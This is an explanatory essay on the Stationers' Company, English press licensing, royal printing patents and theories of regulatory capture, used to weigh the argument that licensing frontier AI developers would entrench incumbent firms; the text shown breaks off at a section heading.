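# The Stationers' Company and the Regulatory-Capture Case Against Licensing Frontier AI

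## What do licensing, monopoly and regulatory capture mean here?

Between 1557 and 1695, English governments controlled printing largely through a London trade guild, the Stationers' Company. Officials read books before they went to press, guild officers searched for illegal ones, and the guild's leading members held the sole right to print many of the best-selling books. Since 2023, some legislators, researchers and heads of AI companies have proposed that firms should need government permission to build or release the most powerful AI systems. Critics answer that this would protect the firms already in the lead. Did licensing the press create a protected trade, and would licensing AI developers do the same?

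The Company began in 1403 as a guild of text writers, illuminators, bookbinders and booksellers who worked around St Paul's Cathedral. By 1557 print was displacing manuscript, and a royal charter that year limited printing to the Company's members and people with a grant from the Crown. A member who recorded a title in the Company's register (an "entrance") gained the sole right to print it. This right, the Stationers' copyright, had no time limit, and authors could not hold it.

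A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so models lose the label as better ones appear. In August 2026, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead of other American developers. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft were also building frontier models, as were Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

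An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter because its developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. People often loosely call these models open source. The Manhattan Institute reported in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) that Chinese laboratories are now the default source of open-weight models worldwide. A developer cannot recall weights that others have copied, so a licensing system would have to act before release.

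The main dates are these:

- **1557:** The Stationers' Company received its royal charter.
- **1586:** Star Chamber, a royal court, confined presses to London and the two universities and tightened the licensing of books.
- **1637:** A further Star Chamber decree limited London to twenty master printers, the printers who could own a press and run a printing house.
- **1641:** Parliament abolished Star Chamber, and its decrees lost their force.
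- **1643:** Parliament brought licensing back by its own ordinance.
- **1662:** The restored monarchy's Parliament put the system into a temporary statute, the Licensing Act.
- **1695:** The Act lapsed, and licensing before publication ended.
- **1710:** The Statute of Anne came into force and gave authors a copyright of limited length.
- **2023:** American senators and AI executives called for licences for advanced AI.
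- **2026:** The US government began to intervene in the release of frontier models, without a licensing statute.

### Permission for a text, a trade or a model

A book licence was official permission to print a particular text, given by a licenser who had read it. Because it covered only that text, even a printer with a spotless record needed a new licence for the next book.

Permission to practise a trade belongs to a person or a firm. Membership of the Stationers' Company worked this way, as did the cap on master printers, which kept many trained men working for wages as journeymen. Modern states license doctors, barbers and pharmacists in the same way.

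A developer licence is government permission that a company must hold before it may train or release a specified kind of AI model. One of the fullest designs, *Certified Safe* (2024), borrows from how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. A company that plans to train a model using more than a set amount of computation, called the compute threshold, must first obtain authorisation. It must also submit details of the model, a timetable, estimates of how the model's capabilities will grow, and safety and security measures. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the company plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model passes, the regulator sets the conditions on which the company may deploy it.

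The threshold is convenient because a developer can estimate the computation before the model exists, but it is also crude. *Certified Safe* itself lists the chance that a compute threshold will fail to filter out safe models as one of the scheme's main difficulties.

This kind of licence resembles a book licence, since an official examines a particular work before the public can have it. But the official's power begins earlier than it did under English press law, which did not require authors to seek approval before they wrote. A developer licence could also become like permission to practise a trade if the examinations cost so much that only a few firms could afford to apply. Whether that happens depends on the price and on where the threshold sits.

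(Copyright licences for training data and open-source software licences are permissions from a private owner and play no part in this argument.)

Whether the United States already licenses AI developers is disputed. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to protect government systems from AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which removed them from public access. OpenAI then limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The left-leaning Center for American Progress called the result a de facto licensing system.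 The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached much the same conclusion in June, in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The government still had not published its framework for frontier models in October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner also wrote the Center's article, so those two pieces are not independent sources.

The label is partly right. No statute required OpenAI to ask for permission, but it had good reason to ask because it had just watched a competitor lose its product. The arrangement still lacks a rule that makes release without permission unlawful and a published explanation of how to get permission.

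A bill under negotiation in the Senate would create a power to block releases. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that the draft would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. A developer could lawfully release a model until the government objected, whereas under a licence it would have to wait for approval, and any delay would hold up the release. The frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require no licence and create no such power. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

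### What the Stationers had a monopoly of

A monopoly is the sole right, or sole power in practice, to make or sell something, and the Stationers had more than one kind. The Company held a monopoly on printing, with few exceptions. An individual member could gain the sole right to a title by entering it in the Company's register. The Crown also sold or gave away royal patents, which granted the sole right to print a title or a whole class of books, such as almanacs or law books. A patent could exclude other Stationers as well as outsiders, so a printer could belong to the Company and still be barred from the trade's most profitable work.

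These rights were separate from censorship in principle, though the two worked closely together. A licence made a book lawful to print, while entrance and patents determined who could profit from it.

A developer licence on the model of *Certified Safe* would not give any company a sole right to anything. The critics worry about entry barriers, which are costs or rules that keep newcomers out of a market. Enough of these barriers could leave AI to a handful of incumbents, the firms already established, even if no firm is granted a monopoly.

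### Stigler's theory

What the critics fear is usually called regulatory capture, and the source usually cited for it is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler. The article argues that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." It never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

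Stigler's argument starts from the state's power to coerce, which no private firm has. An industry with political influence could ask for a subsidy, but a subsidy attracts newcomers, who then share it. His example was the American quota on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the oil industry equally well. Stigler argued that refiners preferred the quota because they would have had to share the cash with every new refinery. He therefore proposed that every industry with enough political power will seek to control entry. An occupational licence controls entry effectively because practising without one is a crime.

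Voters put up with it because each of them loses little. Learning about an import quota takes more effort than the money a voter loses to it is worth, whereas the industry has a strong reason to supply a political party with votes and funds.

Stigler's evidence was suggestive. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not admitted a new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed trucking firms fell from about 21,000 in 1945 to 16,000 in 1959, while the freight they hauled grew immensely. A statistical test on the licensing of eleven occupations gave weaker support. Over half the coefficients were not significant, and Stigler conceded that the results were "not robust."

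Stigler found that politics gives small firms more weight than the market does, which is hard to square with the way people now use his theory. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent. Even an industry that gets the regulation it wants may therefore have to share the gains with its weaker members, so Stigler's theory does not imply that rules always favour the biggest firms.

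The theory has a larger gap in explaining how regulation begins. ProMarket (2021), the magazine of a Chicago research centre named after Stigler, acknowledged that industries have opposed new regulation too often for them to have acquired all of it. The theory better explains what happens once a regulator exists.

Regulation can also favour large firms without anyone having captured it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the view of Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, that a rule may do good on balance and still reduce competition. Proving to the US Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe and effective costs a great deal, and an established company can bear that cost far more easily than a small innovator. Much of the case against developer licences concerns this burden of compliance, and would stand even if every AI company had opposed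 licensing.

### A stricter test for capture

Stigler advised economists to infer the purpose of a law from its effects. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this far too easy. Every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss define capture as the repeated direction of regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself." A person who alleges it should be able to do three things:

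1. Set out what the public interest required, in a form that others could show to be mistaken.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry meant to cause the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Showing that a firm had a motive for capture, or that it benefited from a rule, is not enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss give the example of American limits on cotton dust in factories. An economist noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the limits once they had complied, and presumed that they now valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. That may be true, but inertia, the difficulty of changing any American law, or public support for the limits would also explain why the firms stopped asking.

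Carpenter and Moss's test for capture is hard to meet. Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider the closest American case, does not fully meet it, because proof of the airlines' intent and action remains hard to find. They accept that the test may miss some real capture, but argue that false diagnoses are more common. Nobody can meet the test for an AI developer licence that does not yet exist, so the most anyone can claim is that capture is likely. An executive's testimony in favour of licensing would be evidence of action by the industry, but it would not show what the public interest required.

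Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. In weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. In strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or replaced entirely. A critic who proved that AI companies had influenced a licensing law in their favor would still have to show whether the capture was weak or strong before concluding that there should be no law.

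Stigler had in mind the kind of capture that raises entry barriers. Carpenter and Moss use "corrosive capture" for the opposite kind, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. They think most of the plausible recent cases are corrosive, and point to federal banking agencies that overrode state mortgage laws for the banks they supervised. In the same volume's conclusion, they add that Stigler's model, in which incumbents use regulation to keep out competitors, is becoming less accurate, partly because regulators devoted to one industry have become rarer. But an agency that licensed frontier AI developers would be devoted to one industry, so Stigler's model may fit AI better than it fits most modern regulation.

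The Senate draft could serve either kind of capture. Its power to block models might deter newcomers, and Stan reports that it would override state AI laws, which might relieve incumbents of stricter duties. Neither provision is evidence of capture unless someone shows who sought it and what the public lost.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Rules that protect an industry often have sincere supporters who aren't trying to protect any business. Bruce Yandle illustrated this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) with American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them too, because the laws shut down their competitors for a day. Regulators were content with a rule that was easy to administer. Yandle, an economist, reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s and was surprised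 to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared losing them.

The two groups can support the same restriction without conspiring or even speaking to each other. In England, ministers and bishops could want fewer presses because they feared sedition and heresy, and Stationers because they feared piracy. Likewise, people who fear an AI catastrophe and companies that fear cheaper rivals could support the same licence.

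Yandle's theory helps explain why such rules pass and why they are hard to repeal, but it cannot show whether a given rule is good, since the Baptists may be right about drink. A bootlegger's profit also does not establish capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. If the Baptists would have won the same Sunday law without help, the bootleggers benefited from it but did not cause it.

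## How did English print licensing work?

The written rules were strictest between July 1637, when Star Chamber issued its last decree on printing, and July 1641, when Parliament abolished the court. Rushworth gives the full decree in *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*. Its thirty-three articles set duties for people ranging from archbishops to carpenters, who had to notify the Stationers' Company before building a press.

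A small book of 1640, John Benson's edition of Shakespeare's poems, shows how the steps fitted together. Benson joined the Company in June 1631, and Shrank (2009), in *Reading Shakespeare's Sonnets*, counts twenty-five titles under his name between 1635 and 1643. The edition, which he was preparing in 1639, came mostly from two books that had been out of print for decades, but an appendix added fifteen previously unprinted poems by other writers, including Ben Jonson and Robert Herrick. The Company's register and the book itself document Benson's dealings with the Company and the printer. The decree shows only what the licenser and the searchers should have done, and officials did not always follow it.

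### From manuscript to shop

Benson first needed a licence. The decree gave law books to the senior judges, books on history and state affairs to the secretaries of state, and books on heraldry to the Earl Marshal, who had charge of coats of arms. Everything else, including poetry, went to the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London, who could appoint others to do the reading. (The heads of the two universities could license books too, but only for printing there.)

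For the new poems, Benson had to supply two handwritten copies, including every title, preface and dedication. The old poems also needed a new licence, but for those he could supply two printed copies. The legal historian Deazley (2008) explains in *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637* that publishers had been slipping objectionable passages into new editions of books that had already been licensed.

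The licenser signed both copies to certify that they contained nothing against the Christian faith, the Church of England, the government or good manners. One copy went back to the publisher, and the other stayed in an official registry, where anyone who suspected a change after approval could compare it with the printed book. The licence had to appear at the front of the book with the licenser's name, which made a careless licenser easy to identify.

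The decree set no fee for reading a new book and, for a reprint, allowed no charge beyond the two copies. A licenser could refuse anyone, and the decree set no deadline for a decision and gave no right of appeal.

Benson then entered "An Addition of some excellent Poems to Shakespeares Poems" at Stationers' Hall on 4 November 1639. *Primary Sources on Copyright revisited* (Bently, Bergel and colleagues, 2022) explains that an entry named the owner, described the copy and recorded a fee. The first entry in the register, for a ballad, cost fourpence. The two Stationers who entered *King Lear* in 1607 paid sixpence, according to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia. The real barrier was membership of the Company, since fees this low kept nobody out.

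Benson entered only the new poems, and some later critics have called the edition a piracy. Shrank recounts a rebuttal by the scholar Josephine Waters Bennett, who pointed out that the entry's title openly described the new poems as accompanying Shakespeare's. Bennett also thought that Benson's printer had too much to lose from an illicit book. The register can't settle whether the edition was a piracy, because stationers often sold, shared, mortgaged and inherited copies without amending it, and Benson may have held an unrecorded right to the old poems.

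Benson could not simply buy a press, because the decree allowed presses only to twenty named master printers, the King's Printers and the university printers. Thomas Cotes, who printed Benson's book, was twelfth on the list of master printers. Each of the twenty had to give a £300 bond, backed by guarantors, not to print anything unlicensed. A printer who printed a book without a licence or an entrance also faced a lifetime ban from the trade, so Cotes had good reason to ask about both before starting.

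The archbishop or the bishop, rather than the Company, filled vacancies among the twenty masters, acting with six other members of the High Commission, the Church's main disciplinary court. A place opened only when a master died or lost the position, so a skilled journeyman might wait for years. If he set up a press without permission, he faced the pillory and a whipping through the City of London.

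Before the book went on sale, it had to carry the names of its printer, publisher and author. Cotes also had to bring one copy to Stationers' Hall for the university library at Oxford.

The Company's Master and wardens, its chief officers, could search a printing house at any time, look at what was on the press and ask to see the licence. The archbishop or the bishop could also appoint two master printers to search, so the people inspecting Cotes's shop might well be his competitors. If there was no licence, the searchers seized the sheets and took the offenders to the archbishop or the bishop. They could also seize any book they suspected of attacking the Church or the state, and the article granting this power made no exception for licensed books. Half of most forfeitures went to the King, and the High Commission decided who received the rest.

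### Licence and entrance

Benson's licence did not protect him from rival Stationers, nor did his entrance protect him from the government. The Stationers blurred this difference by also using the word "licence" for their wardens' permission to print, which a member had to obtain before entering a title. *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557* (Deazley, 2008) gives two examples. In December 1557 the Company fined Robert Caley four shillings for printing a book without the wardens' permission. The wardens' permission established that *A sacke full of newes* was John King's copy, but Mary I's Privy Council soon afterwards condemned it as a "lewd play" and suppressed it.

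An entrance carried a right called the Stationers' copyright, which its owner could sell or leave in a will, but only as the Company's rules allowed. The ordinary courts had no part in developing this right. Members had to take trade disputes to the Company's own Court of Assistants before going elsewhere, and that court usually arbitrated instead of punishing one side. It could also have apprentices whipped and striking journeymen imprisoned.

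A Stationer with a valuable copy depended on the Company to grant the right to print it, record that right and rule on any infringement. This worked well enough while everyone who could print belonged to the Company or feared its wardens, but the Stationers needed the state to enforce their rights against anyone else.

### From the charter to the decree of 1586

Official approval of books predated the Company's charter. In 1530 Henry VIII's *Proclamation against Erroneous Books* required Church officials to examine new English books on Scripture before they were printed, and required printers to name the examiner in the book. The rule covered a class of texts but did not limit who could enter the printing trade.

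Mary's charter of 1557 reserved printing to Company members and patent holders. Deazley notes that this was an odd privilege for a London guild, since the custom of the City usually let a member of one company work in another's trade. The charter's preamble complained of heretical and seditious books, but most of the powers it granted were ordinary guild powers to own property, govern members, keep apprentices and search for outsiders' work. A general duty to license books came separately, in Elizabeth I's 1559 Injunctions for the Church, which gave the task to the High Commission.

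Star Chamber joined the two systems by decree in June 1566. Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1566* (2008) traces the link to the words "letters patents" in the first article. The article banned printing or importing any book contrary to statutes, royal orders or letters patents, the documents by which the Crown granted patents. Printing a prayer book covered by someone else's patent now carried the same penalties as printing heresy.

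A printer who broke the rules forfeited the books, spent three months in prison without bail and could never print again. Anyone who sold or bound an illegal book owed twenty shillings for each copy. The Queen took half the money, and the other half went to whoever had seized the books or first reported them. The wardens could open packages at the ports and search shops and warehouses wherever they had reasonable suspicion.

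After one such search, at York in May 1567, the Company's two searchers gave the High Commission a list of unlawful books they had found at the city's booksellers. The list included seventy primers, a kind of prayer book for which William Seres held the patent, but nothing that should have worried the Commission about heresy.

By the 1580s some printers were openly defying the patents, and in June 1586 Star Chamber issued a much longer decree. Its main additions, according to Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586* (2008), confined presses to London, apart from one each at Oxford and Cambridge, and required owners to register their presses with the Company's wardens. According to extracts published with the *Proclamation against Erroneous Books*, owners had ten days to register, and any who failed to do so lost the press and went to prison for a year. Presses had to stand in open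 places where the wardens could inspect them.

The decree also stopped the printing trade from growing. Nobody could use a press set up in the previous six months until deaths and retirements had reduced the number of master printers to whatever the archbishop and the bishop thought sufficient, and the decree did not specify a figure. It limited the number of apprentices, which would reduce the number of trained printers in the next generation. Searchers could now seize equipment as well as books, and they had to melt, saw up or batter presses and type before returning the remains to the owner.

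The decree named the archbishop and the bishop as licensers, and either could approve a book. It also banned printing contrary to the Company's own ordinances, including those on which Stationers' copyright rested. This change was less conspicuous but mattered more to the Stationers. An ordinary member with only an entry in the register could now seek Star Chamber's protection, as holders of royal patents already could.

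### What the 1637 decree added

The 1637 decree, which governed Benson's book, kept the earlier rules and filled gaps in them. Deazley writes that the authorities had previously only encouraged entering titles in the Company's register. The decree made entry compulsory, on the same terms as the licence. It also banned imports of any book to which a Stationer or patent holder had the sole right, so a copyright created by the Company's clerk now applied to copies printed in Amsterdam.

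The figure of twenty master printers was apparently not new, since the decree's wording is "as formerly so now". The decree allowed each master two presses, or three if he had served as Master or Upper Warden of the Company, so the twenty houses could have had between forty and sixty presses in all. The bishops could order any surplus presses suppressed and permit an extra press for a great public occasion.

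The number of apprentices a master printer could keep also depended on rank. A printer who had been Master or Upper Warden could keep three, a member of the livery (the Company's senior rank) two, and a member of the yeomanry (the junior rank) one. A senior printer could therefore have both an extra press and more apprentices to run it.

In return, the decree helped journeymen find work. An unemployed journeyman could go to the wardens, who had to take him round the master printers until one hired him. A master had to accept one journeyman on these terms even if he didn't need him, and a journeyman who refused a job could go to prison. Star Chamber said it made these rules because lack of work had driven journeymen to secret printing.

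Other articles of the decree covered suppliers. They named the only four founders allowed to cast type. Carpenters, smiths and founders had to tell the wardens whose press or type they were making, and landlords had to report any room let for printing. Books from abroad could land only at the Port of London, where a scholar chosen by the bishops opened the packages alongside the Company's officers. Importing books in English was illegal. Nobody could sell books, even from an ironmonger's shop, without seven years' apprenticeship in the trade.

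To print anything, a secret printer therefore needed the carpenter, the typefounder and the landlord to keep quiet, and each of them risked punishment for doing so.

### Parliament rebuilds the system

In 1641 Parliament abolished Star Chamber and the High Commission, the two courts that enforced the decree. On 14 June 1643, by then at war with Charles I, it passed *An Ordinance for the Regulating of Printing* (British History Online, 1911). Parliament began the ordinance by blaming unlicensed presses for attacks on religion and government. It then complained that some printers had pirated the Company's most profitable books, partly in revenge against agents who had informed on them.

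The ordinance restored licensing, with licensers chosen by either House of Parliament in place of the bishops. It required entrance "according to ancient custom". Nobody could reprint a member's copy without the owner's consent, or the books reserved to support the Company's poor without its officers' consent.

It also created the harshest search powers so far. The wardens and Parliament's own officers could break down doors, carry off presses to Stationers' Hall and arrest anyone involved in an illegal book, from the author to the person who stitched the pages. Prisoners had to pay the people who arrested them for their "pains and charges" before they could go free.

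The ordinance set no limit on the number of master printers, presses or apprentices. Parliament kept licensing, a register of property and searches without such a limit, which suggests that these controls did not depend on the cap.

Further measures followed in 1647 and 1649. None of this legislation survived the return of the monarchy in 1660, because no king had assented to it. Charles II's government could not realistically revive Star Chamber either, so it asked Parliament for a statute.

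A first bill failed in 1661 because the Commons would not exempt the houses of peers from searches. The Act passed in 1662 exempted them unless the King or a secretary of state issued a special warrant. Its text, British History Online's *An Act for preventing the frequent Abuses in printing*, follows the 1637 decree closely. It restored the limits of twenty master printers, four typefounders, two or three presses, and one to three apprentices, along with the £300 bond. This time Parliament reduced the number of masters gradually, by admitting no new ones until death or other causes had brought the total down to twenty. After that, the archbishop and the bishop would fill vacancies.

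The penalties were milder. A first offence barred a printer from the trade for three years, and a second barred him permanently. Judges could add a fine, prison or corporal punishment, but not death or the loss of a limb. The penalty for building a press without notifying the Company was £5. Anyone who printed, imported or sold a book that someone else owned the right to print forfeited the copies and owed 6s 8d for each, half to the King and half to the owner. If the owner did not sue within six months, anyone else could sue and collect the owner's half.

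The rules for searches changed more. The wardens now had to bring a constable, and needed knowledge or "probable reason" before entering a house or shop. They took offenders to a justice of the peace instead of a bishop. They could seize a book as suspicious only if it was unlicensed, a limit that the 1637 decree had lacked. They also lost control of searching, since the King's messengers could now search under a warrant from the King or a secretary of state. From 1663 Roger L'Estrange, the government's Surveyor of the Press, had much of the responsibility for suppressing books, and he also licensed many books.

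Deazley's *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008) lists other relaxations, including the end of the rule that every reprint needed a new licence. Deazley also says Parliament dropped the controls on typefounders, but the Act still limits their number to four.

Parliament made exceptions for people and places. York could have a press as long as it didn't print Bibles or works that belonged to the Company or its members. Booksellers already trading in Westminster Hall could continue there. One clause allowed a single Stationer, John Streater, to keep printing as if the Act had never passed.

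The Act was to last two years. Parliament renewed it in 1664 and 1665, let it lapse in 1679 and revived it in 1685. It expired for good in 1695, having been in force for about twenty-seven of the thirty-three years after 1662.

### Content rules and trade rules

Some provisions are hard to classify because the government justified restrictions on the trade as a way to control content. The preamble to the 1662 Act called limits on the number of presses the surest way to prevent seditious books, and the 1637 duty to employ journeymen had a similar purpose. The table sorts the rules by what they controlled. The content column covers what a book could say and who had to approve it, and the trade column covers who could print, sell or own it. Searches and penalties usually served both, so they have their own column.

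| Instrument | Content rules | Trade rules | Searches and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1557 charter** | A preamble against heresy and sedition; the duty to license came separately, in 1559 | Only Company members and patent holders may print | Guild searches for outsiders' work |
| **1566 decree** | No printing or importing of books contrary to statutes or royal orders | The same ban protects royal patents | Searches of ports and shops; forfeiture, three months' prison, a ban from printing; 20s a copy for selling or binding |
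| **1586 decree** | The archbishop or the bishop must approve books | Presses only in London, Oxford and Cambridge; a register of presses; no new ones for the time being; limits on apprentices; state backing for the Company's ordinances | Seizure and destruction of presses; a year's prison for not registering one |
| **1637 decree** | Licensers divided by subject; two copies; new licences for reprints | Compulsory entrance; twenty masters; two or three presses each; one to three apprentices; four typefounders; no imports of books in English | Searches at any time; £300 bond; a lifetime ban for printing without licence or entrance; pillory and whipping for an unauthorised press |
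| **1643 ordinance** | Licensers appointed by Parliament | Compulsory entrance; protection for copies owned by the Company and its members; no caps | Forced entry; seizure of presses; arrest of authors and printers |
| **1662 Act** | Licensers divided by subject; one copy, or two for English books if the licenser asks | Compulsory entrance; protection for patents and entered copies; the 1637 caps, with masters reduced gradually to twenty | Searches by wardens with a constable, or by the King's messengers; £300 bond; a three-year ban, then a permanent one; 6s 8d for each infringing copy |

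## Who held the royal patents, and who was shut out?

In 1577 ten men held royal patents that gave them the sole right to print most of the books English people were sure to buy, including the Bible, the prayer book, the school grammar and the yearly almanac. Other printers had to make a living from the remaining books, and over the next nine years some of them petitioned, pirated and went to court to get a share of the patented ones.

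### A right from the Crown

Unlike a Stationers' copyright, which covered a single title and never expired, a patent usually ran for a set number of years or for the holder's life. It could also cover books nobody had written yet. John Day's patent of 1559, for example, gave him William Cuningham's *Cosmographical Glass* for life and, for seven years, the sole right to any original work he paid someone to compile.

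The Crown could give a patent to someone with no printing experience, so royal favour was a second way into the trade. The Crown's legal authority to grant patents was less certain. Deazley cites the legal historian L. R. Patterson, who found that people at the start of the sixteenth century seem to have taken this authority for granted. No court had tested it by the 1580s.

The best list of the patents comes from a complaint that London printers made in August 1577, together with glass sellers and cutlers, against privileges granted to private persons. The table gives the book patents they listed, with details of the holders from Deazley and from *London, Volume 6*, an old history of the city.

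| Books | Holder in 1577 | Who he was |
|---|---|---|
| Bibles, Testaments and official documents | Jugge | The Queen's Printer |
| Law books | Richard Tottell | Patent holder since 1559; Upper Warden of the Company in 1567 and 1568 |
| The ABC and the catechism | John Day | Under Warden in 1566; also held the psalms in metre |
| Almanacs and prognostications | James Roberts and Richard Watkins | Stationers |
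| Latin school books | Thomas Marshe and Thomas Vautrollier | Vautrollier, "a stranger" (a foreigner), also had the Latin New Testament |
| Music books | William Byrd | A composer, whom the petitioners called "a singing man" |
| Psalters, primers and prayer books | William Seres | Upper Warden in 1561 and 1565 |
| The Latin grammar | Francis Flower | A gentleman from outside the trade |

Patent holders interpreted their patents as broadly as they could. Byrd, for example, argued that his sole right to print music also covered printing ruled paper.

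Several of these patent holders ran the Company. In 1566 its Master and Upper Warden were the two Queen's Printers, John Cawood and Richard Jugge, and Day was Under Warden, so all three officers with the power to search printing houses held patents. Day became Master in 1580 and that year destroyed the printing equipment of his son Richard, who had printed the ABC and the psalms without his father's permission, although the patent was partly Richard's.

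Flower's patent on a school grammar is the plainest example of the system. Other people printed and sold the book and paid him for the right to do so. Deazley quotes the historian C. B. Judge, who described Flower as "merely a gentleman who farmed out his patent for £100 a year". Economists call this kind of income rent, because the owner collects it for holding a scarce right rather than for making anything. Nobody would have paid Flower for a book that any printer could legally produce, so the fee is a rough minimum for the monopoly's annual value. The money came from the people who bought grammars for schoolboys.

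Day is harder to judge. Estimates made during lawsuits near the end of his life valued his patents for the ABC and the psalms at £200 to £500 a year, several times what Flower received. But Day also printed the books himself, and he invested heavily in John Foxe's *Book of Martyrs*, the largest publishing project England had yet seen. A steady income from schoolchildren and churchgoers may have helped him take that risk.

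### How many people did the patents hurt?

The petitioners of 1577 estimated that the patents harmed about 175 printers, a figure later accounts sometimes round up to 200. That figure can't be a count of printing businesses, since Harvey reports that London had only twenty-three printing houses in May 1583, with fifty-three presses between them.

The 175 people come to just over three for each of those presses, which is believable, since a press needed men to pull it and others to set the type. The petitioners had probably counted journeymen as well as masters, and perhaps some booksellers, because they claimed to speak for "Printers and Stationers". The match is only approximate because the two figures are six years apart. Some of the 175 must also have worked in the patentees' own shops, where the patents kept them employed.

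Six printers who held patents owned about twenty presses, or 38 percent of the total. If each ran one house, the other seventeen houses had about thirty-three presses, roughly two apiece. So the printers without patents owned most of London's presses but lacked safe work for them.

### From petition to piracy

The petitioners warned that the patents would ruin printers along with their wives, children and apprentices. They also appealed to the public interest, complaining of excessive prices and inaccurate printing. The patents stayed in force, and by the early 1580s some printers had started printing the protected books anyway.

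Their leader, John Wolfe, had begun a ten-year apprenticeship with Day in 1562, but left after seven years and went to Germany and Italy to study printing. He belonged to the Fishmongers' Company, so the Stationers' charter gave him no right to print in England. Wolfe and his allies, among them Roger Ward, William Holmes and John Charlewood, pirated the Queen's Printer's books, Flower's grammar, and Day's ABC and catechism. These were sensible choices because the books were certain to sell and bishops had no reason to object to a catechism that every child already used.

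Day sued Ward and Holmes in Star Chamber in 1582, relying on the decree of 1566. Ward admitted printing 10,000 copies of the ABC with the catechism, in type that imitated Day's. The Stationers wrote in a petition to the Privy Council that when they protested to Wolfe, he told them he would print all their books if he lacked work. Wolfe went to prison in 1582 for opposing the Queen's prerogative over printing.

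That autumn the unprivileged printers appealed to the Privy Council, saying that the patents had brought them and their families into extreme misery. William Seres the younger, who now held the patent for psalters and prayer books, wrote to the Lord Treasurer, Lord Burghley, to rebut them. He said they wanted only private gain, and he rejected what he described as their argument, that everyone should be free to print "all good and laufull bokes" and that the Queen had no right to grant anyone the sole printing of a book.

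That is an opponent's summary, and the surviving report of Wolfe's similar opinion also comes from a complaint against him. Still, the two accounts agree that the rebels wanted freedom to print *lawful* books, which neither opponent had any reason to invent. The rebels were asking for open trade in texts that the authorities had already approved, and they did not challenge censorship.

In December 1582 Christopher Barker, Queen's Printer since 1577, instead told Burghley that patents were often unprofitable and that London had too many printers for the work available. Barker held the most prestigious patent, so he had good reason to blame the number of printers rather than the patents. But he may have been partly right, since letting every printer print the catechism would not have made people buy many more catechisms. His account implied that the number of printers should be reduced, which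 Star Chamber set out to do in 1586.

### The settlement of 1583 and 1584

The Privy Council appointed a commission, which reported in July 1583 and upheld the patents as lawful. In return, the patentees agreed to "releeve the poorer sorte". On 8 January 1584 they presented a list of titles they would give up for the use of the Company's poor. Harvey names Barker, Tottell, Watkins, Day, a Master Newbery and the men who held rights from Henry Denham among those who surrendered books.

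The Master, wardens and assistants decided who would benefit from these titles, and the poor got no right to print them. An unprivileged printer therefore now depended for work on the goodwill of the men he had been petitioning against. Day kept the titles he printed most.

Wolfe did much better. He "acknowledged his error", and the Company admitted him as a member and gave him a share in Day's patent for the ABC and the catechism. Within a year or two, he and Francis Adams were complaining indignantly in Star Chamber that others were infringing a patent they shared. He later became a Company officer and helped search for secret presses.

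The patentees gave Wolfe, their most capable opponent, a share of the profits, and so never had to defeat his argument. The share cost them far less than losing the patents would have, and the remaining rebels lost their leader.

### Robert Bourne's challenge

Flower continued to sue, bringing a Star Chamber case in November 1585 against Thomas Dunn and Robert Robinson for printing the grammar, and another in February 1586 against Robert Bourne and others. Robinson argued deferentially that, however far the Queen's prerogative reached, she could not wish the private gain of a few people to ruin a great number of her subjects.

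Bourne was blunter in his answer of 3 February 1586, complaining that there was "almost no liberty lefte for printinge but for ballettes and toyes", meaning ballads and trifles, which would not keep a printer's family in bread and water. He argued that the patents also raised prices and lowered the quality of printing. He said that learned lawyers believed such grants were void, and he asked for a trial under the ordinary rules of the common law.

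The choice of court mattered because Star Chamber was in effect the Privy Council sitting as a court. Bourne was asking judges closely tied to the Queen's own advisers to decide whether her grants were valid. Deazley thinks the legal advice Bourne received may well have been right, but no common-law court took up the question. The patentees petitioned for their privileges in May, and Star Chamber issued the decree confirming them in June.

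Bourne exaggerated about the ballads, since any Stationer could still enter a new sermon, play or history and own it forever. But a new book might not sell, and a printer had to pay for the paper before he found out. The patents had given their holders exclusive rights to the books that carried almost no such risk, which were the books a small printing house needed most.

### The English Stock

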